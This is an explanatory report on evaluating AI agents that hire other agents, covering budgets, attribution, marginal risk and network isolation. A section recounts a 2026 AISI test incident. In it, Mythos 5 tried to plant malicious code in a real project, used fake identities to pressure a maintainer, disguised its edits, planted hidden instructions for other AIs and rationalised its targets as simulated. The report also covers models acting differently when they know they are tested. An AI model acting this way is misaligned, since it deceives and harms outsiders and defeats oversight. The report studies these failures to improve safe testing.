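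### Why a ceiling is not a forecast

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest figures for what evaluations miss. Most of its authors work at Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. A perfect chooser that picked the best model for each question would have cut the error rate by 54 percent on average, compared with the top model on each benchmark. One that picked the best answer from all models and all ten runs would have cut it by 82 percent.

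These percentages are averages across benchmarks, so a small improvement on an easy test counts as much as a large one on a hard test. On a set of simple Python problems, perfect choice raised the score from 97.4 to 99.5 percent, cutting error by 80 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do long tasks on the command line, it raised the score from 40.8 to 49.0 percent, cutting error by 14 percent. Average accuracy rose from 82.4 to 88.8 percent, which cut average error by only about 36 percent. The Terminal-Bench figure is probably the most relevant for an evaluator worried about long, difficult tasks.

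Luck can also make a ceiling too high. Suppose 21 models answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. After one run each, at least one model will almost always have the right answer to any given question, so an evaluator who counts those questions as solved would report a ceiling near 100 percent. But nobody choosing a model beforehand could expect more than 50 percent. The ceiling has to use each model's true chance of success. A few runs give only a noisy estimate of that chance, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The 75 in the worked example would be too high for the same reason if A and H solved different tasks each time they took the test.

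Fowler and colleagues show that this error shrinks with more runs, and they use the trend to estimate the ceiling with unlimited runs. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their correction lowered the ceiling from 53.6 to 49.1 percent. The 54 percent figure includes this correction. The correction may still be inaccurate, because in their simulations the error followed a predictable curve only after about 50 runs, and they had ten.

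The 82 percent figure needs much stronger assumptions. All 21 models must run ten times on every question, and a judge must then recognize a right answer every time, at no cost. The runs alone cost an average of $9.34 per question, against 17 cents for the top model. A perfect judge can also make a test trivial. This method scored 100 percent on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, but anyone could match that score by submitting all four options and having the judge pick the right one.

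Some fields have a nearly perfect judge. A programmer can run the tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. In these fields, the 82 percent figure is a better guide to what a patient person with money could achieve, so an evaluator estimating the most harm a system could do should give it more weight than one assessing, say, medical advice.

Even then, a ceiling doesn't predict what a hiring agent will do. Orchestrators lack the knowledge needed to reach it, as the poor choices in DecisionBench and the poor self-forecasts in MarketBench show. Fowler and colleagues write that their frontier is not a strategy for deploying models. A ceiling is also not a strict upper limit, because it assumes that one agent does each task from start to finish. A team can sometimes combine partial results to solve a task that none of its members could solve alone.

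### Budgets as curves

As the *APEX-Accounting* results showed, an evaluator can easily mistake the effect of a bigger budget for a benefit of hiring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured the budget's effect by varying how much computing a model uses while it works on a task (test-time compute).

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also estimates models' time horizons, defined here as how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. With less than 30 million tokens, no model could finish one simulated network attack that would take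 an expert about 20 hours. None of these agents hired anyone, so the whole gain came from their own extra work.

The effect of a bigger budget varies greatly from test to test. AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
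|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computing may still be important in programming despite the small gains, because the typical budgets there were already high. AISI reports gains of about 25 percent on the two computer-work benchmarks when it raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had stopped improving within the small typical budget.

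Scores also depend on whether the test reveals which answers are correct. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On HLE, the extra attempts added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. Evaluators who allow hiring also have to decide whether to provide this feedback. An agent that can check a helper's work against the answer key will look much better at hiring than one that has to judge the work itself.

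For these reasons AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound. With hiring, an evaluator needs two curves, one for the agent alone and one for the agent with those it can hire, both plotted against total spending. Suppose an agent alone solves 50 tasks at $1 per task and 58 at $5, and with hiring it solves 62 at $5. Hiring added 4 tasks at that budget, and the other 8 of the 12-task gain came from spending more.

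The curves may also cross. Hiring has overhead, because the agent has to find a helper, explain the task and check the result. At $1, A might therefore do better alone, while at $50 it might have stopped improving alone but still benefit from a specialist. A test at only one budget could give the wrong impression of whether hiring helps at others. When both curves are flat, one number for each is enough. For other curves, METR's note suggests different summaries, such as the cost of reaching a fixed score, which would suit cases where hiring saves money without raising the score.

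Money is a better unit than tokens because a remote agent's provider charges a price but may not reveal how much computing it used. Prices change quickly, so the evaluator has to date them, as Gao and colleagues did by using the prices of April 29, 2026. Time also needs a separate limit, since ten helpers working at once may cost the same as one helper working alone but finish in a tenth of the time.

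In its note, METR describes a measure that divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. A helper that charges $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per right answer on average, while one that charges $3 and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs $3.33. The calculation assumes that the client can recognize failure and try again, and that the attempts are independent.

### Hiring strangers

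As of December 2026, there seems to be no published evaluation in which an agent searches a live directory, pays a stranger and is scored on the finished task. Several studies have tested parts of this process.

In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a real directory. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT store and Google Cloud Marketplace, wrote 2,952 tasks, and ran about twenty promising agents on each. They then tested how well search methods found agents that had succeeded. With the best method, only 38 percent of the top five results were agents known to have solved the task. When the search started from a general goal instead of a specific request, that method's figure fell to 21 percent.

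The true figures may be higher, since the researchers never ran most of the agents on any given task and a language model graded the results. But the main finding, that agents with similar descriptions often performed differently, is plausible and matters for hiring. Giving candidates a small trial job improved the rankings substantially. A hiring agent could do the same if its budget covered the trials, and B should include that cost. However, Wu and colleagues scored the search methods, not an agent that used the results to do its own work.

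Other tests of search are smaller or more artificial. *AgentHub* (2025), which proposes a registry of agents, tested search on eight agents running on live servers and measured how often the right one appeared among the top results. *SSR* (2026) used 1,000 invented agent cards and 250 queries, citing the lack of a known public benchmark that combined A2A-style cards with search queries and directories of different sizes.

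*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested payment in a simulated market where 25 agents, based on five models, posted tasks, bid for them, did the work and paid each other. Compared with agents that did all their own tasks, the market produced better work and 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) per completed task. The researchers set the value of each task themselves, at five or more times a standard cost, so the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

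The market also had problems that a test with free helpers would miss. Buyers could recognize excellent work and obvious failures but not much in between, and they underpaid for 14 percent of the adequate work. Negotiation used so much computing that contracts for single tasks weren't viable, and the researchers had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. An agent that needs help with one unusual problem has no similar tasks to bundle with it. Liu and colleagues also chose every participant, so no buyer dealt with an outsider whose abilities were unknown.

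A direct test of hiring would need more than one comparison. The evaluator could give the agent a budget and a directory of agents for hire, then record whom it hired, when, and at what price. Running the agent alone on the same budget would show how much hiring added. Sending the original tasks straight to the hired agents would show how much of the result a user could have bought without the first agent.

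## Which model the hired capability should be charged to

When a weak model passes a test with a strong model's help, the evaluator has to decide whose ability the test measured. In the NVIDIA experiment, for instance, Qwen3-8B probably owed most of its gain on HLE to GPT-5. If the evaluator attributes the whole score to Qwen3-8B, all of it counts toward the threshold at which Qwen3-8B's developer must add safeguards. The evaluator could instead attribute the score to GPT-5, or work out how much Qwen3-8B added.

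### The case for counting the whole arrangement

The number of models involved in an attack makes no difference to the victim. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk statistically, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behavior over a stated period. Expected harm depends on the data, computing and setting as well as on the model, so it can rise while the model stays the same. Gaining access to a market of remote agents changes the setting. On this view, a score from testing the model alone describes a situation that many users won't be in.

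A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and pass tasks to one another. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system.

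In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results.

The idea builds on Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues add an economic reason to expect this. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and standards such as A2A let the specialists find each other. Agents could also buy the skills they lack. If someone then introduced a much better orchestrator, the network's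 abilities could jump, and people might not notice immediately.

The financial example is less persuasive than the general argument. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and one capable agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could write the same report. The paper also relied on evidence that most models could not complete programming tasks longer than about three hours. AISI has since estimated that limit at about 14 hours for the best models on large budgets. As single agents improve, they need to hire fewer others. The argument is stronger for things an agent can't acquire by becoming more capable, such as private data, and for work where price matters.

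### Better coordination with the same agents

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a group's abilities could jump. In its model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that choose without coordinating average 2.5 points in equilibrium, while agents in pairs that reliably take opposite roles average 4.

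To coordinate, each agent carries a record of the roles it has taken, which its partners can read imperfectly. If an agent's record suggests that it usually goes, it tends to go again and its partner defers, which reinforces both records. Whether stable roles emerge depends on the loop gain, which is the product of four factors: how long the records last, how well agents interpret them, how well the platform transmits them and matches partners, and how firmly the roles are established. Differences between agents sustain themselves if the loop gain is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

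Pairing agents with opposite records, instead of at random, doubles the loop gain. A platform with a gain of 0.6 could therefore reach 1.2 by changing only its matching rule. Each agent's score on a solo test would stay the same, so Puelma Touzel concludes that tests of single agents won't detect the change. But if agents are too poor at interpreting the records, no matching rule will produce stable roles.

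This result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one type of game, in which agents always benefit from taking opposite roles. It assumes that the population is very large, that each agent responds to average behavior, that agents present their records honestly, and that the list of task types never changes. Puelma Touzel tested it with simulations, not with real AI agents. The gain is a higher payoff in a game, which is quite different from solving a problem that no member could solve. The roles also form without an orchestrator, so the model describes a self-organizing crowd better than it describes one agent hiring others.

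There is better support for the narrower claim that coordination can change results while the models stay the same. In data-analysis tests by Sourati and colleagues, working as a team of copies helped GPT-5.5 but hurt stronger models, and solo tests miss both effects.

### The case against

OpenAI is already responsible for what GPT-5 can do. If evaluators also attribute GPT-5's abilities to every model that can call it, they count one capability many times and report many dangerous models when there may be only one. Restricting the other models would achieve little, because a person could hire GPT-5 directly.

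Full counting also makes it hard to tell models apart. With basic tools, the six models that Su and colleagues compared in the NVIDIA experiment scored between 4.6 and 35.1 percent on HLE. With the first pool of helpers, they scored between 19.7 and 34.6 percent, and GPT-5 fell from first place to fifth. An evaluator who ranked them by these scores would conclude that GPT-5 was less capable than an eight-billion-parameter model that was mostly calling GPT-5. On an open market, weak models would score nearly as high as the strongest agent for sale, so the developer of a small, harmless model might have to adopt the same safeguards as the developer of a frontier model.

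The pool also changes daily. A developer that tests a model in January can't know what a vendor will offer in June, so an unchanged model could later cross its threshold. Someone who favors full counting could rightly reply that the danger has increased and that a rule shouldn't ignore this. That is a reason for someone to watch the market, but a poor one for holding a developer responsible for a product it neither made nor controls.

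### Marginal contribution

A model's marginal contribution is its score with hiring minus the best score that the user could get from the same pool, on the same budget, without the model:

M(A | P, B) = S(A | P, B) − U(P, B)

Here U(P, B) is the user's best score without A. In the earlier example, A solved 62 tasks with H's help and H solved 60 alone, so A's marginal contribution is 2 tasks.

In the NVIDIA experiment, GPT-5 with basic tools was the obvious alternative to using an orchestrator with the first pool. It scored 35.1 percent on HLE, 74.0 on FRAMES and 77.7 on τ²-Bench, at 30.2 cents a question. The table shows how many points each orchestrator scored above or below these scores. The costs are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

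| Model in charge | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B | +2.0 | +2.3 | +2.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +0.2 | −2.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.5 | −5.1 | −5.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −15.4 | −21.6 | −21.9 | 19.7 |

A negative number means the user would have done better without the orchestrator. Since the user can ignore the orchestrator, an evaluator can treat its contribution as zero. Qwen3-8B therefore added nothing, even though access to the pool raised its HLE score by 26 points. Orchestrator-8B, the same model after training in delegation, added 2 to 2.5 points on all three benchmarks. This result is sensible because the developer is responsible for the skill that the training created, not for GPT-5's knowledge.

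The budget can change the answer considerably. If the user can spend only 10 cents a question, GPT-5 with basic tools is too expensive, and the best affordable alternative that Su and colleagues measured is GPT-5 without tools. It costs 6.2 cents and scores 23.4 percent on HLE and 66.3 on FRAMES. Orchestrator-8B's marginal contribution then rises to 13.7 points on HLE and 10.0 on FRAMES. Both contributions are probably too high, since GPT-5-mini with tools might have been a better cheap option. Saving 21 cents won't matter to someone who needs one answer, but it adds up to $21,000 for someone who repeats a task 100,000 times.

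The orchestrator's measured contribution also depends on the pool and the task. With the second pool, the best alternative was probably Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools. Orchestrator-8B beat that baseline by 2.2 points on HLE and 2.8 on τ²-Bench, but by 10.3 on FRAMES. An evaluator who reported only one of these figures could make the orchestrator look almost useless or quite important.

The formula also needs a small correction, because a user can turn delegation off. When hiring from the second pool, GPT-5 scored 3.4 points below Opus 4.1 on HLE, so under the formula it would add nothing to a pool of weaker models. To estimate the most a user could do, an evaluator should use the model's solo score or its score with hiring, whichever is higher. GPT-5's contribution is then 15.3 points.

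Marginal contributions also don't add up to the whole. In the earlier example, A and H together solve 62 tasks. Without A the user would lose 2 of them, and without H the user would lose 12, since A solves 50 alone. That leaves 48 tasks attributed to neither agent, although a user with neither would solve none. When a task needs both agents, it is counted twice, because removing either one loses the whole task. The measure is therefore useful for deciding whether to withhold one model while the others remain available, but it isn't a way to divide responsibility among developers.

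### Users, vendors and speed

The user's best score without A depends on who the user is. Suppose an expert can get 60 from the pool, while a beginner who doesn't know which agent to choose gets only 30. If A brings both to 62, its marginal contribution is 2 for the expert and 32 for the beginner. The NVIDIA comparison assumes a user who knows that GPT-5 is the best model in the pool and can set it up with the right tools.

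For some dangers, the relevant user is a beginner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold for weapons of mass destruction that applies when an AI gives "material uplift" to non-experts. Developers can measure this with an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. To isolate the value of an orchestrator, they would need to give both groups access to the pool but only one group the orchestrator. Such a study costs much more than an automated benchmark, and developers would still have to judge how much uplift is material. The paper criticizes the quoted framework for never defining this.

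Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that models judged safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A vendor might refuse a direct request for a whole job, but may be unable to judge the job's purpose when it sees only a fragment. The baseline, which measures what the user could get without the orchestrator, should therefore count refusals. If evaluators test only with harmless practice tasks, vendors have no reason to refuse, so the baseline will be too high and the orchestrator's measured contribution too low.

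Scores per task can also hide differences in scale and speed. Suppose a person and an orchestrator each get 60 percent of tasks right by hiring agents, but in one day the person can manage 50 tasks and the orchestrator 10,000. The orchestrator's marginal contribution per task is zero, yet it solves 6,000 tasks while the person solves 30. The evaluator can measure this difference by giving both the same deadline and counting the tasks each one solves.

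A difference this large is realistic. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention AI systems that moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes to AI that can outperform large human organizations. However, the user's baseline should include what the user could do with a short script. If a script could send 10,000 tasks to the same vendor, the baseline would also be 6,000. Speed adds to the orchestrator's contribution only when the work requires decisions that a script can't make, such as whom to hire for an unusual problem or whether to reject a result.

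The measure has no clear meaning when an AI pursues a harmful goal on its own, because there is no user who would otherwise have hired the same agents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a similar exception. It first estimates risk without language models and then calculates how much the models add, but it notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. In those cases, evaluators should attribute the full score with hiring to the model, even if a person could have bought the same help.

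### The dispute over marginal risk

Developers already use this kind of reasoning in their safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds and promised safeguards. They usually refer to marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline situation. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of these frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

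Meta's framework comes closest to the formula above. Under it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, includes a section on marginal risk that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

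The argument for this approach is that safeguards take time and money but add little safety if a user can do the same harm with another model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this for open models that only reproduce capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, though it adds that most evaluations don't measure models against such a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers safety frameworks most valuable when a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools.

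*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. It recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Evaluators should do the same when they measure the effect of hiring, because doubling a success rate adds 1 percentage point if it starts at 1 percent and 40 points if it starts at 40 percent.

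Critics mostly accept the idea of a baseline but object to one that includes competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* itself warns that each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and a rival's model. Total risk can then grow undetected.

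Other industries also use comparative rules. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, whereas the clauses in AI frameworks can let a company move toward the standards of its least careful rival. Williams and colleagues remark that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

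They also doubt that a company can make the comparison reliably. It would need to know a rival's real capabilities and safeguards, some of which are confidential. Even an accurate comparison may not justify weaker safeguards, because people with bad intentions may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. Accidental harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use an error-prone model, whatever rivals offer.

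A developer's marginal risk can also be much smaller than an equal share of the total when several developers could each cause the same disaster. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing it, the total risk is 99.2 percent. Without one of them, it is still 96 percent, so each developer can claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. In the discussion of the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS*, one participant argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, but this estimate fails when the risks overlap.

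Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each owner could argue that protecting the worker in their mine alone would not have prevented the cancer. Courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable. The 48 tasks charged to neither A nor H in the worked example raise the same problem.

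Hiring makes the baseline problem worse because every new agent for sale raises what a user can get without the model under test. Suppose the best score available from the market is 60, and ten developers release orchestrators one after another, each scoring 2 points above the previous best. Each has a marginal contribution of 2, but the tenth scores 80. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the general pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers specify whether their baseline includes modern AI.

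With a fixed-date baseline, evaluators would attribute all 20 points to the last orchestrator. They would also eventually attribute the whole market's progress to almost any competent model, which brings back the double counting. Evaluators therefore need to report the full score with hiring as well as the marginal contribution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a separate appendix on competitors, provides a precedent for reporting both. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's regular risk reports are meant to state a model's absolute risk candidly even when its marginal risk is small. An orchestrator's low marginal contribution can justify lighter safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't make the total capability on the market any safer.

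## Testing with and without network access

An agent needs a network connection to hire a stranger, but an open connection also lets it search the web for the test answers and contact people who never agreed to take part. Evaluators also can't repeat a run exactly, because websites and the agents for hire keep changing. Cutting the connection solves these problems, but the test then measures only what the agent can do alone, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for realistic tests.

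### Looking up the answers

Many benchmarks are on the public web, often with their answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent finds them. They gave six sets of mostly medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba that searches the web over many steps, and logged the pages it opened. Another language model judged whether any of those pages contained both the question and its answer. The table gives the agent's percentage scores with web search off and on, and the percentage of questions for which it found a leaked answer.

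| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Leaked answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24 |
| MMLU (medical part) | 92.0 | 94.9 | 8 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3 |
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 3 |
| HLE (149 biomedical questions) | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 1 |

Search raised the score on MedXpertQA by 12 points, although the agent found leaked answers to only 1 percent of the questions. Most of that gain must have come from ordinary research, which the agent could also do for a user, so a test without network access would miss that ability. MedMCQA is older, and exam-preparation sites have copied it widely. The agent found leaked answers to about a quarter of its questions, and its accuracy after seeing one was usually above 95 percent. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, leaks explain 5 or 6 of the 15 points that search added.

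Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percent. This figure appears to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall but 20.8 percent on questions whose search results included no benchmark-related sites. The comparison is valid only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2 percent on questions without such sites and 86.1 percent on the rest, which would mean that leaks lowered its score if the two groups were equally hard. More likely, the agent searched longer on hard questions and so found more copies of them. The 4 percent is therefore not a safe upper limit.

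Leakage also depends on the agent. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product from Google, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA. Tongyi Deep Research did so for 3 percent of the whole set. Published scores with web access combine the effects of research and leaks. Wang and colleagues cite Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which scored 25.4 percent on HLE without the web and 38.6 percent with it. Those two scores alone can't show how much of the 13-point gain came from finding the questions online.

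Hiring makes leaks harder to detect. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks alone and 62 by hiring a live vendor, but the vendor looks up the answers to 5 tasks that neither could have solved otherwise. Without those lookups, hiring would have added 7 tasks instead of 12. The evaluators can't make this correction, because the vendor's searches don't appear in their log. Blocking the hiring agent's browser wouldn't have prevented the searches.

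Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, logs of every search, and private or newly generated questions. When the system can use a live vendor, only the private or new questions still help, and only for a while, because sending a question to a vendor reveals it to someone outside the test.

### The July 2026 incident

A model with network access can also harm people outside the test, as AISI discovered in July 2026. AISI's cyber tests use simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' cyber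 classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behavior. Both choices were common practice and, like counting hired agents, were meant to find out the most a model can do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions directed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

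In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code and, when someone challenged the code in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

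One agent came close to recruiting helpers. It left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. The agents began to share work over the open internet even though nobody had given them a directory or a hiring budget. The runs therefore weren't independent, and a later agent's score could include an earlier agent's work.

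The activity began on July 25. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation.

AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behavior. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. The agents also had no instruction to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave safely. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the agent did the same things in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

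### Whether the model thought its targets were simulated

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and wrote in its reasoning that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether this explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Agents on long tasks periodically replace the full record of their work with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, where software made up the outside world's replies. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person.

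With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It therefore seems unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked only because of an honest mistake about who was real.

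Mythos 5 also had poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks caused it, though they had no details of the training. Anthropic also judged the conduct harshly, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes it as severe overreach and dishonesty.

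AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or less. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. This is a concern for hiring tests because a model with money and agents to hire could get around some of those obstacles.

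Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognized more often that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models' alignment improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

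### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation activity that week. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments.

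Under the network rule in the August incident report, staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in the cyber ranges. AISI also planned fine-grained controls on what a connected agent can reach, which it already had in its other evaluations. By late October, according to Anthropic, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also promised extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

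A more capable model could still find a way around these measures, which AISI describes as one phase of continuing work. AISI warns in its incident report that no organization's defenses stay sufficient indefinitely, and AISI (2026) later added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Monitoring alone is a weak safeguard if it only reveals the damage later, a point that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made to the press (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

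Attempts to keep a test offline can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but did not find the fourth until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

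Evaluators therefore have to check that the connection is off instead of trusting the test's description. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security site, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its network access, give it passwords they can cancel quickly, and practice emergency shutdowns.

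### Four ways to set up a hiring test

An evaluator who wants to measure hiring has more choices than turning the internet on or off.

| Set-up | What it can show about hiring | What it can't show | Repeatable? | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | The solo score, and which tasks the model expects to fail | Any gain from hiring | Yes | Very low if the isolation works |
| Recorded or simulated services | How the model searches, chooses, negotiates and pays | How much real specialists would add | Mostly | Very low if the isolation works |
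| Closed pool | The gain from known helpers | How the model finds strangers and what their private resources add | Yes, if the pool stays frozen | Low |
| Filtered live access | The gain from real vendors at real prices | How the model would score on a later market | No | Substantial unless someone checks what the model sends |

An offline test gives the solo score, and it can also measure how well a model predicts its own success, which is one skill that good hiring requires. To measure this, the evaluator can ask the model to estimate its chance of success on each task, as Fradkin and Krishnan did. But a model that predicts its failures well may still write bad requests or choose bad helpers.

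Recording works well for agent directories. The evaluator can save thousands of agent cards on one day and let every model search the same copy. Recording works badly for the hired agents, because each client words its request differently and the recording contains replies only to requests already sent.

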